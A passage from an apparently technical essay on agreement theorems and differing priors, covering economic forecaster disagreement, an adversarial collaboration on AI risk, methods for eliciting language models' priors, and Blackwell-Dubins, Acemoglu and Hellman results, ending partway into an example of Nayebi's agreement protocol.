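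Their figures on individual forecasters allow a more direct test. They sorted the forecasters into thirds each year, from pessimistic to optimistic. For growth forecasts more than a year ahead, someone in the most optimistic third had a 66% chance of being there again the next year and a 7% chance of moving to the most pessimistic third. If views did not persist, both figures would be about 33%.

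A common prior makes this hard to explain. The forecasters can see the survey's earlier rounds. If two of them share a prior, each one's next forecast, averaged over everything they might privately learn, must equal the forecast based on the public record alone. This average is the same for both, so the record can't be used to predict whose forecast will be higher next time. A forecaster with unusually good private information might often make extreme forecasts, but they would be high in some years and low in others.

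The persistent differences might still not be differences in priors in the ordinary sense. Patton and Timmermann cannot tell from their data whether forecasters have different priors, use different statistical models, or learn from different past years. This ambiguity matters less for Aumann's theorem than it seems, because a state in the theorem describes the whole situation, so people who trust different models of the economy assign different probabilities to the states. Forecasters might also publish figures that differ from their beliefs for professional reasons, and Patton and Timmermann cite evidence that differences in objectives explain some of the disagreement about inflation.

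Other studies have used the same survey. Lahiri and Sheng fitted a model of Bayesian learners who differ from one another, according to Binder, McElroy and Sheng's *Term Structure of Uncertainty*. In *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009) found that disagreement about growth, unemployment and other real quantities widened by about 40% in recessions. In Patton and Timmermann's model of US growth forecasts, disagreement widens in a recession because forecasters rely less on recent data and more on their long-run beliefs, which is where they differ.

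### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project whose participants, unlike the forecasters, had to explain their views to one another. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

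For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
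| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimated odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even their small changes to the project's arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain much of this disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But by the participants' own estimates, the answer to one of the top cruxes would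 close only about 5% of the gap.

The remaining difference was mostly about what to compare AI with. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups knew both facts but disagreed about which was the better guide. They also gave different weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This is close to what we would expect from people with different priors, although the institute doesn't rule out that motivated reasoning played a part.

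The project chose people because they disagreed, so we can't use it to estimate how often two people's priors differ. It also concerned a question whose answer nobody can check for decades. Scientists who design experiments with their opponents have data to argue over, but even they seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and about 41% that the matter was complicated. One participant rejected the question on the grounds that scientists' priors are not relevant to science.

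Other stubborn disagreements are partly due to differences in information. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites experiments in which conversations with an AI system, using evidence chosen for each believer, durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting all evidence. In its own experiments, the conversations weakened belief even when people thought they were talking to a human. Many of these believers apparently lacked relevant facts and were willing to consider them.

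Nayebi's claim about two humans is almost certainly true if read literally, because a common prior requires them to give exactly the same probability to every state. It is more useful to know how far apart their beliefs are, which varies widely. The forecasters, who could all study decades of statistics on growth, typically held long-run beliefs about it within half a percentage point of each other. On AI risk, where there are no such statistics, two careful groups' estimates differed by a factor of hundreds.

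### In what sense a language model has a prior

A language model stores numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. They do not include a list of possible states of the world with a probability for each. Saying that the model has a prior means that its answers change with the evidence as they would if it had started from certain probabilities and applied Bayes' rule. If no probabilities fit its answers in this way, the model has no prior in the sense of Aumann's theorem.

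The obvious way to find out whether people and AI systems start from the same beliefs is to ask them. *LLM-Prior* (2025) describes a model that received descriptions of a coin and turned each one into a probability distribution over the coin's bias. The model used *Beta distributions*, which we can think of as starting from complete ignorance and adding imaginary tosses.

| Description in the prompt | Distribution | Imaginary tosses | Most probable bias after 8 heads in 10 |
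|---|---|---|---|
| No particular belief | Beta(1, 1) | none | 0.80 |
| Confident that the coin is fair | Beta(5, 5) | 4 heads, 4 tails | 0.67 |
| Strong belief in a bias towards heads | Beta(18, 2) | 17 heads, 1 tail | 0.89 |

These distributions are sensible, but they represent the beliefs of the person in the prompt. The model translated a belief into mathematics, and its answer changed completely when the belief did. Gul complained that people have no "before" at which to look for a prior, and language models present a similar problem. A prompt is a kind of information, but we can't remove it to find the model's prior, because the model gives no answers without one, so any prior we attribute to it depends on how we ask.

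The prior a model states may also differ from the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) therefore examines separately whether a model's predictions reflect its stated prior and whether they respond to examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It does this by inferring the beliefs that would best explain the predictions.

### A prior from a chain of answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, avoided asking for a prior at all. They borrowed a method that psychologists use on people. To find what GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, assumed about how long men live, they took these steps:

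1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask what age he will reach.
2. Pick a new current age at random between 1 and the model's answer.
3. Ask again about a man of that age, with no memory of the earlier question, and repeat.

The experiment used 100 chains of 12 rounds each. If the model is Bayesian, the chains' final answers are a sample from its prior.

To see why, let *h* be a lifespan, *d* a current age and *p*(*h*) the model's prior. Suppose that at some round the answers are already distributed as *p*(*h*). Drawing an age for each answer gives pairs (*h*, *d*) with probability *p*(*h*) · *p*(*d* | *h*). The model is then given only *d* and draws a new lifespan from its posterior, *p*(*h* | *d*). The old lifespan had this same distribution given *d*, so replacing it leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, and the new answers are also distributed as *p*(*h*). Once the chain reaches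 the prior, it therefore stays there, and under fairly general conditions it reaches the prior from any reasonable starting point.

Zhu and Griffiths tried the method on questions for which psychologists had already run such chains with people. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, the running times of films and the baking times of cakes, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, most for the reigns of the Pharaohs. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. On questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene, GPT-4's prior also resembled the human one. On most measures, this prior predicted the model's answers to new questions slightly better than a uniform prior did. For protective causes, the correlation was 0.79 with GPT-4's prior and 0.72 with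 the uniform one.

The match between human and AI starting beliefs is only rough. Zhu and Griffiths had no raw human data for these comparisons, so they judged the match by eye from published graphs.

The proof also requires the ages in step 2 to come from the distribution that the model assumes, and *PriorProbe* warns that a mismatch can bias the result. The model must also draw its answers at random from its posterior, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed what can happen if it doesn't.

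Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the result of ten coin tosses and asked it to predict the number of heads in a hundred. They then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted proportion of heads and asked again, repeating this to form a chain of predictions. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, which would mean that GPT-4 expected nearly every coin to be rigged. Chains with human participants had shown the same pattern.

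Cui and Yu pointed out that a model with no prior could also produce chains that end at all heads or all tails. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The next ten simulated tosses might give 8 heads, or 6, and the number keeps changing from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a coin that always lands heads gives ten heads every time, and likewise for tails. Of the chains that start at 7 heads, 70% end at all heads and 30% at all tails.

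Cui and Yu test for a true prior by starting the chains from different places. The final distribution is the same each time if the model has a true prior, but depends on the start if the model copies proportions. On the coin question, GPT-4o mini appeared to copy proportions. GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at all heads, which Cui and Yu also attribute to the procedure. Three models passed the test, but with different priors. Those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku favored roughly fair coins, while Llama 3.1's favored mostly tails. On lifespans, all the models passed and reached similar distributions.

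Cui and Yu did not run the test on GPT-4, so they offer another explanation of its coin result but do not refute the first. If people also tend to repeat the proportion they have just seen, the same doubt applies to the human chains. GPT-4 and people might then agree about coins because they share a habit of answering, though the lifespan result looks more secure.

### The same questions for people and models

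*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people and language models directly. In one scenario, 348 people and two models estimated how likely it was that a man was the pilot. The average estimate was about 77% for people, 87% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People's estimates were also lower than the models' after updating. In one version of the scenario, the median posterior was 93.5% for people, 99% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude. In the other, it was 77.5% for people and 95% for both models.

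The people's estimates also differed from one another, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 6 or 7 for GPT-4o's repeated answers and less than 4 for Claude's. From these figures we can calculate the typical gap between two respondents (the square root of the average squared difference). It is 20 to 22 points for two people, about 22 for a person and Claude, and about 19 for a person and GPT-4o. On this question, then, a person would initially disagree with a language model about as much as with another person.

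However, disagreeing with a model would differ from disagreeing with other people. Other people err in both directions, so their average is close to the typical person's view. A model gives nearly everyone the same answer, and here that answer was higher than most people's. It may also be more accurate, since most pilots are men and people may underestimate the proportion.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) reached a similar result with a hybrid system, which turns a question in ordinary language into a small probabilistic model and then calculates the answer. In three experiments, the distribution of its answers matched people's judgments about as closely as people's judgments matched each other. Because the system updates by explicit calculation, this is evidence that a machine can start from human-like assumptions, but not that a language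 model would update correctly from them unaided.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all released in February 2025 or earlier. Newer models' starting beliefs may be closer to people's or further away. The coin results also show that models of the same generation can differ.

### Shared text and different learners

The starting beliefs of people and language models probably overlap, because both stages of a model's training, first on human text and then on ratings of its answers, reward it for sounding like someone with ordinary human expectations about cakes, films and lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths found such expectations in language models, though they consider it unclear how models acquire them from text.

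Text also contains knowledge that most people lack, which is probably why GPT-4 did better than people on the Pharaohs' reigns. The gap is probably due to missing information, since a person who saw a list of reigns would presumably revise their estimate. Text also contains the beliefs of millions of writers who disagree with each other. A model that predicts text well must be able to continue both an optimist's essay and a pessimist's, so the view it expresses depends partly on whose writing the prompt resembles.

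The main argument that people and AI systems start from different beliefs concerns how they begin learning. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) argues that a child can learn a language from the speech around it because it is born with expectations about what any human language can be like. A language model starts without these expectations and needs about a million times as much data. To give a model a substitute for them, the researchers trained it only on artificial sequences, each produced by a randomly generated system of causes and effects. Without any training on natural language, the model learned to predict some from the examples in its prompt.

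The experiment shows that what a model expects before it sees any evidence depends on its training, and that this training need not involve people. It is weaker evidence about models trained on trillions of words, because a learner's starting point matters less the more data it has. By that reasoning, people and language models should be closest on everyday matters, which are common in the text the models learn from. GPT-4 resembled people on everyday matters such as lifespans, films and cakes, but also on the effect of a protein on a gene.

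The differences could be larger on questions with little relevant data, but they would also be harder to interpret. Zhu and Griffiths used their chains to ask GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, and got a median of 2042. A 2023 survey of experts gave 2047. The dates are close, but GPT-4 may have been trained on similar forecasts and could be repeating them. People also disagree with each other on these questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of about 200 in the odds of catastrophe, so a system that matched the sceptics would have been as far from the concerned group as the sceptics were.

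## When can information remove a difference in priors?

Suppose the two inspectors of the buried pipe start from different priors. A still thinks the fault is equally likely to be in any of the nine sections. B gives section 3 twice the weight of any other section, so his prior is 2/10 for section 3 and 1/10 for each of the rest. He has no evidence for this extra weight that he could share with A. Each inspector knows the other's prior, the gauges work as before, and the fault is again in section 1. They take turns announcing their probabilities that the fault is in section 3 or 4, the sections under the road.

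| Speaker | Figure | States the announcement rules out | States still open to both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 3/5 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1/2 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

The announcements rule out the same sections as they did when the priors were equal, and both inspectors end up knowing that the fault is in {1, 2, 3} and nothing more. Of these, only section 3 is under the road. A gives it one part in three, or 1/3, and B gives it two parts in four, or 1/2. If they go on talking, they will repeat these numbers, and neither will learn anything because each can predict what the other will say. The conversation shrank the gap from 4/15 to 1/6, but it removed only the part of the disagreement that came from the gauges.

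The rest of the difference remains because conditioning rules out some states and rescales the probabilities of the others, keeping the ratio between any two remaining states the same. B thinks section 3 is twice as likely as section 1, while A thinks they are equally likely, and this won't change until one of those sections is ruled out. A camera lowered into section 2 would find nothing, leaving A's probability for section 3 at 1/2 and B's at 2/3, still 1/6 apart. A camera lowered into section 3 would also find nothing, but it would remove the difference because both probabilities would fall to 0.

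### Evidence that both parties read in the same way

Most evidence doesn't rule anything out. It only multiplies an agent's odds by a likelihood ratio. Suppose two agents see the same signals and use the same likelihood ratios. Both sets of odds are then multiplied by the same numbers, so the ratio between them never changes. In logarithms, with *O*<sub>A</sub> and *O*<sub>B</sub> for the two agents' odds,

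log *O*<sub>A</sub> − log *O*<sub>B</sub> = the same constant after every signal.

Suppose A initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so A's odds are 81 times B's. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. The first column shows the number of signals in favour of the hypothesis minus the number against it.

| Net signals in favour | A's probability | B's probability | Gap |
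|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.640 | 0.353 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.877 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 0.9996 | 0.966 | 0.034 |

A's and B's probabilities come within 0.05 of each other after eight net signals, which takes about 24 signals on average if each signal points the right way two times in three. A's odds are still 81 times B's in the last row. The probabilities are close only because both are near 1, where even a large difference in odds makes little difference to the probability. Eight net signals against the hypothesis would bring them together near 0 in the same way.

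Shared evidence can also push probabilities apart before bringing them together. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 10%, the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, moves the first to 0.9% and the second to 50%. The gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 49.

The same arithmetic applies to the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whose median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe ended at 0.12% and 20%. If both groups gave each signal a likelihood ratio of 2, three net signals against a catastrophe would bring their estimates within five percentage points of each other. It would take fourteen net signals in favor of a catastrophe to bring them equally close.

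### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about people who have different priors but receive the same information as events unfold. QuantEcon's lecture on their theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, compares it with Aumann's, in which agents have the same prior but different information.

Let *P* and *Q* be the two agents' priors over infinite sequences of observations. After *n* observations, let *d*<sub>n</sub> be the largest gap between the probabilities the two agents give to any future event. The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that *P* gives a positive probability to every event to which *Q* does. Under this condition, *d*<sub>n</sub> shrinks to 0 with probability 1 according to *Q*. If *Q* also gives a positive probability to every event to which *P* does, both agents are certain from the start that their opinions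 will merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement on what events are possible.

The proof follows the ratio between the probability that *Q* gave to the data so far and the probability that *P* gave to them.

1. New data multiply this ratio by *Q*'s forecast of those data divided by *P*'s forecast of them.
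2. Under absolute continuity, the ratio settles down to some positive, finite number. This again holds with probability 1 according to *Q*.
3. Once the ratio has settled, further data hardly move it, so the two agents' forecasts of those data must be nearly the same.

The ratio does not have to converge to 1. The agents will agree about what comes next even if one predicted the past much better than the other.

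Two people can come to agree about the next event long before they agree about the whole future. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads with probability 0.11 and an optimist expects 0.89. These are the forecasts they would make if each had started with a uniform prior and then seen seven tosses, all tails for the sceptic and all heads for the optimist. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After *n* tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(*n* + 9), which falls below 0.05 after about 130 tosses. But *d*<sub>n</sub>, which covers every future event, including the coin's long-run share of heads, falls more slowly. In QuantEcon's simulation it fell from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses, and by QuantEcon's approximation it would take nearly 14,000 tosses to reach 0.05.

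The condition requires more than agreement about which finite records could occur. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has exactly a 60% chance of heads on each toss, and another is certain that the chance is exactly 40%. Both regard any finite record of tosses as possible. After a million tosses they still forecast 0.6 and 0.4, because each attributes the results to chance, whatever they are. They fail the condition because the first person gives probability 1 to a long-run share of 60% heads, and the second gives it probability 0.

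The theorem also guarantees merging only with probability 1 under the agents' own priors, so merging could still fail in the actual world. Strictly, it does not cover QuantEcon's coin. The sceptic and the optimist both spread their belief over all possible biases, so each gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 0.65, and a separate theorem is needed to show that they merge when that is the true bias. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) avoids this problem by using betting instead of probability. It shows that if two forecasters' predictions do not converge, someone who bets against their forecasts can discredit at least one of them by winning.

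### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Blackwell and Dubins's agents come to agree about future observations, but people usually want to know about something for which the observations are only evidence. The inspectors, for example, care about tomorrow's sensor reading only as a sign of whether the pipe leaks. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked what happens if the agents are slightly unsure how the observations relate to what they want to know.

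Suppose a sensor reports "wet" or "dry" every day, and both inspectors see every report. If both know that the sensor is right 75% of the time, they will eventually see about 75% wet reports or about 25%, and either way they will both become certain of the answer. Now let each have a small doubt. A starts with a probability of 1/3 that the pipe leaks, and B with 2/3. A is 99% sure that the sensor's accuracy is within a quarter of a point of 75%, and B is 99% sure that it is within a quarter of a point of 76%. Each reserves the last 1% for the possibility that the reports have nothing to do with leaks, in which case any share of wet reports is equally likely. After enough reports, they reach these probabilities of a leak:

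| Long-run share of wet reports | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1/3 | almost 1 | about 2/3 |
| 75% | almost 1 | 2/3 | about 1/3 |
| 25% | almost 0 | 2/3 | about 2/3 |
| 24% | 1/3 | almost 0 | about 1/3 |
| Anything else | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the share is 75%, A sees what she expected from a leaking pipe. B expected 76%, and with enough data he can tell the difference. He concludes that the sensor is one of the useless ones and returns to his prior. Whatever the share turns out to be, their probabilities end up about a third apart or more. Before the first report, each is 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not.

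This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins' result. In the second row, both inspectors forecast that about 75% of future reports will be wet, so their forecasts of the sensor's reports have merged even though they still disagree about the leak.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the problem is general. In any model where each agent is certain what the signals mean, we can add an arbitrarily small doubt about their meaning that leaves each agent nearly certain of learning the truth, but also nearly certain that the two agents' beliefs will stay apart by more than some fixed amount. They conclude that long shared experience justifies the common prior assumption less well than economists usually suppose.

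In B's reasoning, more wet reports can count against a leak. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that agreement can fail even if more wet reports always count in favour of a leak, although disagreement is then no longer nearly certain.

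How much this matters in practice depends on the form of the doubt. The inspectors in the example have unnaturally sharp expectations, with probability dropping abruptly a quarter of a point from the centre. Acemoglu and colleagues also examined smoother expectations. If the probability of a surprising accuracy falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution, a small doubt does not prevent agreement. If it falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance from the expected accuracy, even a small doubt prevents agreement. This slower decline often arises when someone who believes in a normal distribution is unsure how wide it is.

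But the lasting gap may be small. Suppose both inspectors start at 1/2 and the probability falls off as the square of the distance. Let *y* be the difference between the accuracies they expect, and *x* the sum of those accuracies minus 1. If the sensor behaves as one of them expects, the formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives a final gap of about

*y*² / (*x*² + *y*²).

If two parties expect the sensor to be 70% and 80% accurate, their permanent disagreement is about 4 percentage points, and if they expect 60% and 90%, it is about 26. With smooth doubts like these, permanent disagreement is large only if the parties' opinions about the sensor differ greatly.

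The disagreement may also take a very long time to appear. In the first example, suppose exactly three quarters of the reports are wet. Both inspectors are more than 99% sure of a leak after 100 reports, and still are after 10,000, because B cannot yet tell 75% from 76%. B's confidence falls back to 2/3 only by about 100,000 reports. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this pattern is general too. When the doubt is small enough, the agents' beliefs stay close together for as long as we like before they diverge, and for most questions we run out of data well before then.

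Large differences over what evidence means matter sooner than small ones. If the two groups in the AI risk project assigned different likelihoods to the facts they shared, more facts of the same kind would not necessarily bring them into agreement.

### Differences that stop mattering

New evidence may overwhelm a difference in priors. The difference can also become irrelevant to the agents' present beliefs, however large it was.

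Take three states. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and B's are {1} and {2, 3}.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's prior | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B's prior | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A common prior that fits | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When A learns that the state is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 is twice as likely as 2. When B learns that it is 2 or 3, he thinks 3 is three times as likely as 2. Otherwise, each learns the state exactly. A common prior only has to reproduce these two ratios, so the three states need weights of 2 : 1 : 3, or probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. This prior leads to exactly the posteriors A and B have, even though neither ever held it.

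This can happen because a prior sets both the relative weights of the states within each of an agent's cells and the relative weights of the cells themselves. Once A has read her gauge, she no longer uses the weights of the cells, which is where she and B differed most. Everything they conclude from then on, including what they infer from each other's announcements, depends only on the weights within cells. They will therefore reach agreement by talking, just as they would if they had shared a prior.

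Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, argues that when we ask whether two agents can disagree, we should ignore their historical priors (the ones they actually started with) and check whether any single prior would fit both agents' present beliefs.

In joint work that the thesis includes, Hellman and Samet showed when such a prior is guaranteed. Call the list of all the agents' partitions a *partition profile*, and the list of their posteriors, one for each cell, a *type profile*. Assume that Aumann's procedure for finding what is common knowledge reaches every state. A partition profile is then *tight* if splitting any cell of any agent would cut the states into parts that the procedure could no longer join. For two agents there is an easy test. The profile is tight exactly when

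number of A's cells + number of B's cells = number of states + 1.

The example above has four cells and three states, so it is tight. Hellman and Samet proved that in a finite tight profile every type profile fits some common prior, so we could give A and B any posteriors and still find one. If the profile isn't tight, the type profiles that fit a common prior are *nowhere dense*. This means there is a whole range of type profiles that fit no common prior arbitrarily close to any type profile.

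A cycle of four states shows why. Let A's cells be {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and B's be {2, 3} and {4, 1}. A common prior *p* would have to match four ratios. A's posteriors fix *p*(2)/*p*(1) and *p*(4)/*p*(3), and B's fix *p*(3)/*p*(2) and *p*(1)/*p*(4). When we multiply the four ratios around the cycle, everything cancels:

*p*(2)/*p*(1) × *p*(3)/*p*(2) × *p*(4)/*p*(3) × *p*(1)/*p*(4) = 1.

So the odds that the two agents state must also multiply to 1. Suppose A thinks state 2 is twice as likely as state 1, and all the other odds are even. The product is then 2. If we give state 1 a weight of 1, states 2, 3 and 4 each need a weight of 2. But B gives states 4 and 1 even odds, so state 1 would also need a weight of 2, which means no common prior exists. If B instead thought state 4 was twice as likely as state 1, the product would be 1, and the prior (1/7, 2/7, 2/7, 2/7) would fit.

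Ann and Bob's beliefs about rain had this form. Three of the four odds were even and the fourth was 0.4 to 0.6, so the product of the four odds was 2/3.

Hellman and Samet's general proof works the same way. Starting from one state, we assign weights by moving from state to state within cells, using the stated odds at each step. If agents give some probability to every state they can't rule out, a common prior exists when every route to a state gives it the same weight. In a tight profile, only one route to each state never doubles back, so the weights can't conflict. Every extra route adds an equation that the posteriors must satisfy, and a slight change to one posterior is enough to violate it.

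Few realistic situations are tight. If each agent has a private signal, and every value of one signal can occur with every value of the other, the profile is tight only in trivial cases. If each signal has ten possible values, there are 100 states and only 20 cells, but tightness would require 101 cells. Economists have used this kind of model since Harsanyi introduced it. Hellman and Samet's result means that the common prior assumption excludes nearly all the beliefs the agents might have in such a model.

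### Measuring what is left

If no common prior fits, we can ask how far the agents are from having one. Samet's two regions of possible priors then do not meet, and Hellman defines the *prior distance* from the gap between them. For two agents it is

δ = the smallest value of ½ Σ | *p*(*s*) − *q*(*s*) |,

where the sum runs over all states *s*, *p* can be any of A's possible priors and *q* any of B's. Half this sum is the largest gap between *p* and *q* in the probability of any event, the same measure that Blackwell and Dubins applied to forecasts. The prior distance is 0 exactly when a common prior exists.

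After their conversation, the inspectors with unequal priors both know that the fault is in {1, 2, 3}. Each has only one cell left, so each has only one possible prior over these sections, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for A and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for B. The prior distance is ½ × (1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6) = 1/6, which equals the gap between their final figures.

Hellman proved that if two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most δ. With δ = 0, this is Aumann's theorem. It also can't be common knowledge that both agents expect to gain more from a bet than δ times half the difference between its best and worst outcomes. Suppose δ is 1/6 and A sells B a ticket for £5 that pays £12 if the fault is in section 3. B values the ticket at £6 and A values it at £4, so each expects to gain £1. The outcomes are £12 apart, so the limit is 1/6 of £6, which is also £1. No other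 bet with outcomes £12 apart could give both of them a higher expected gain.

The ticket that Ann sold to Bob also reaches the limit. The prior distance in their example is 1/22. The ticket's payments ranged from £0 to £22, half of that range is £11, and 1/22 of £11 is the 50 pence that each of them expected to gain.

Hellman wanted to answer the claim that anything can happen once economists give up the assumption of common priors. The limits show that when agents nearly share a prior, any disagreement that is common knowledge among them must be small. If δ were below one in a billion, a bet that promised both sides more than a few pennies might require stakes of billions of dollars.

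Even agents whose priors are far apart can agree on some questions. Hellman showed in 2007, using a slightly different measure, that disagreement depends on how the question aligns with the difference between the priors. Suppose the repair takes one day if the fault is in section 1, no time if it is in section 2, and half a day if it is in section 3. Both inspectors expect half a day, because B's extra probability on section 3 is taken equally from sections 1 and 2, whose average repair time is also half a day.

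Hellman also showed that refinement cannot increase the prior distance. Splitting one of A's cells adds a weight that her beliefs leave open, so her region of possible priors cannot shrink and its distance from B's cannot increase. Suppose someone tells A privately whether the fault is in section 2, and B knows that she has been told but not what. Her cells become {1, 3} and {2}, and the prior distance falls from 1/6 to 1/8. If B then learns privately whether the fault is in section 1, his cells become {1} and {2, 3}. There are now four cells for three states, so the profile is tight, the prior distance is 0, and the prior (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) fits both agents.

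For two agents, Hellman's upper limit on the number of refinements needed is the number of states plus 1, minus the number of cells at the start. For the inspectors, it is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The limit doesn't depend on how far apart the priors were, but unlike Aaronson's limit on the length of a conversation, it depends on the number of states. For the two agents with ten signal values each, it is already 81.

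The guarantee that refinement reduces the prior distance applies to the situation as a whole, not to each part into which public news may divide it. Suppose both inspectors learn together that the fault is not in section 2. This also takes two refinements, one for each inspector. A now gives section 3 a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 2/3, and both know this. A common prior still exists by Hellman's definition, because a prior that puts all its weight on section 2 conflicts with neither inspector's beliefs, but it is useless to them because they have just ruled out section 2. Public evidence can even widen the gap, as it did for the two people who started at 0.1% and 10%.

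Hellman's proof also doesn't guarantee that refinements will happen. It assumes that they keep happening and limits how many are needed. In the exchange with unequal priors, the third announcement was the last to split a cell, and the inspectors could not have split another by talking longer. They would need new evidence, such as footage from a camera lowered into the pipe. A protocol that relies on Hellman's limit therefore has to specify where its refinements come from.

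## How does an agreement protocol work without a common prior?

Nayebi's protocol is meant to produce, through conversation, the refinements that Hellman assumed. Agents with different priors tell each other their expected values, and what they learn splits the cells of their information partitions until a single prior is consistent with everyone's beliefs. They then continue the conversation as if they had shared that prior from the start.

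Nayebi (2026) revised the protocol in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI. One motive was that some earlier models of how AI systems learn what people want assume a common prior. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a robot and a person act together while the robot works out the person's goal, and Nayebi notes that the model implicitly gives both the same prior.

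### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi's framework, *⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement*, extends Aaronson's (ε, δ)-agreement, which already allowed more than two agents, to *M* objectives and to *N* agents with different priors. The agents can be people or AI systems. Each objective has its own set of states, and *D* is the size of the largest set. Each agent has its own prior and its own partition, and the partitions are common knowledge, as in Aumann's model.

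The agents succeed if, for every objective *f* and every two agents *i* and *k*,

Pr( |*E*<sub>i</sub>[*f*] − *E*<sub>k</sub>[*f*]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where *E*<sub>i</sub>[*f*] is the expected value of *f* under agent *i*'s own prior, given everything *i* has learned by the end. In Aaronson's condition, both expected values come from one shared prior. Here each agent uses its own.

To run such a protocol, agents need some knowledge of each other's priors as well as common knowledge of the partitions. When B hears 1/3 from A, he can rule out states only if he knows what figure she would have given in each of her cells, which depends on her prior. The two inspectors could do this because each knew the other's prior. For agents with limited computation, Nayebi similarly assumes that each can sample from the others' priors.

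### The steps of the algorithm

The agents take the objectives one at a time. For each objective, they follow these steps:

1. Every agent sends its current expected value of the objective.
2. Every agent splits its cells, separating states in which it would have received different messages.
3. A procedure searches for one prior that fits all the agents' posteriors. If there is none, the agents go back to step 1.
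4. Once the procedure finds such a prior, all the agents condition on it.
5. They run Aaronson's protocol from that prior until they reach agreement.

The messages travel along a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the agents without forming a loop. Suppose a third inspector, C, can speak to B but not to A. A tells B her figure, B updates and tells C his, C updates and replies to B, and B replies to A. B's figure depends on what A told him, so some of A's information reaches C. A tree that connects *N* agents has *N* − 1 links, so one pass out and back takes 2(*N* − 1) messages.

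Step 3 is a larger version of the calculation for the cycle of four states. The agents' posteriors fix certain ratios, and each ratio gives a linear equation that the unknown prior must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, either finds a prior or shows that none exists.

The algorithm works well for the earlier example with two agents and three states. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and B's are {1} and {2, 3}. Let the objective be 1 in states 1 and 3, and 0 in state 2.

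| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
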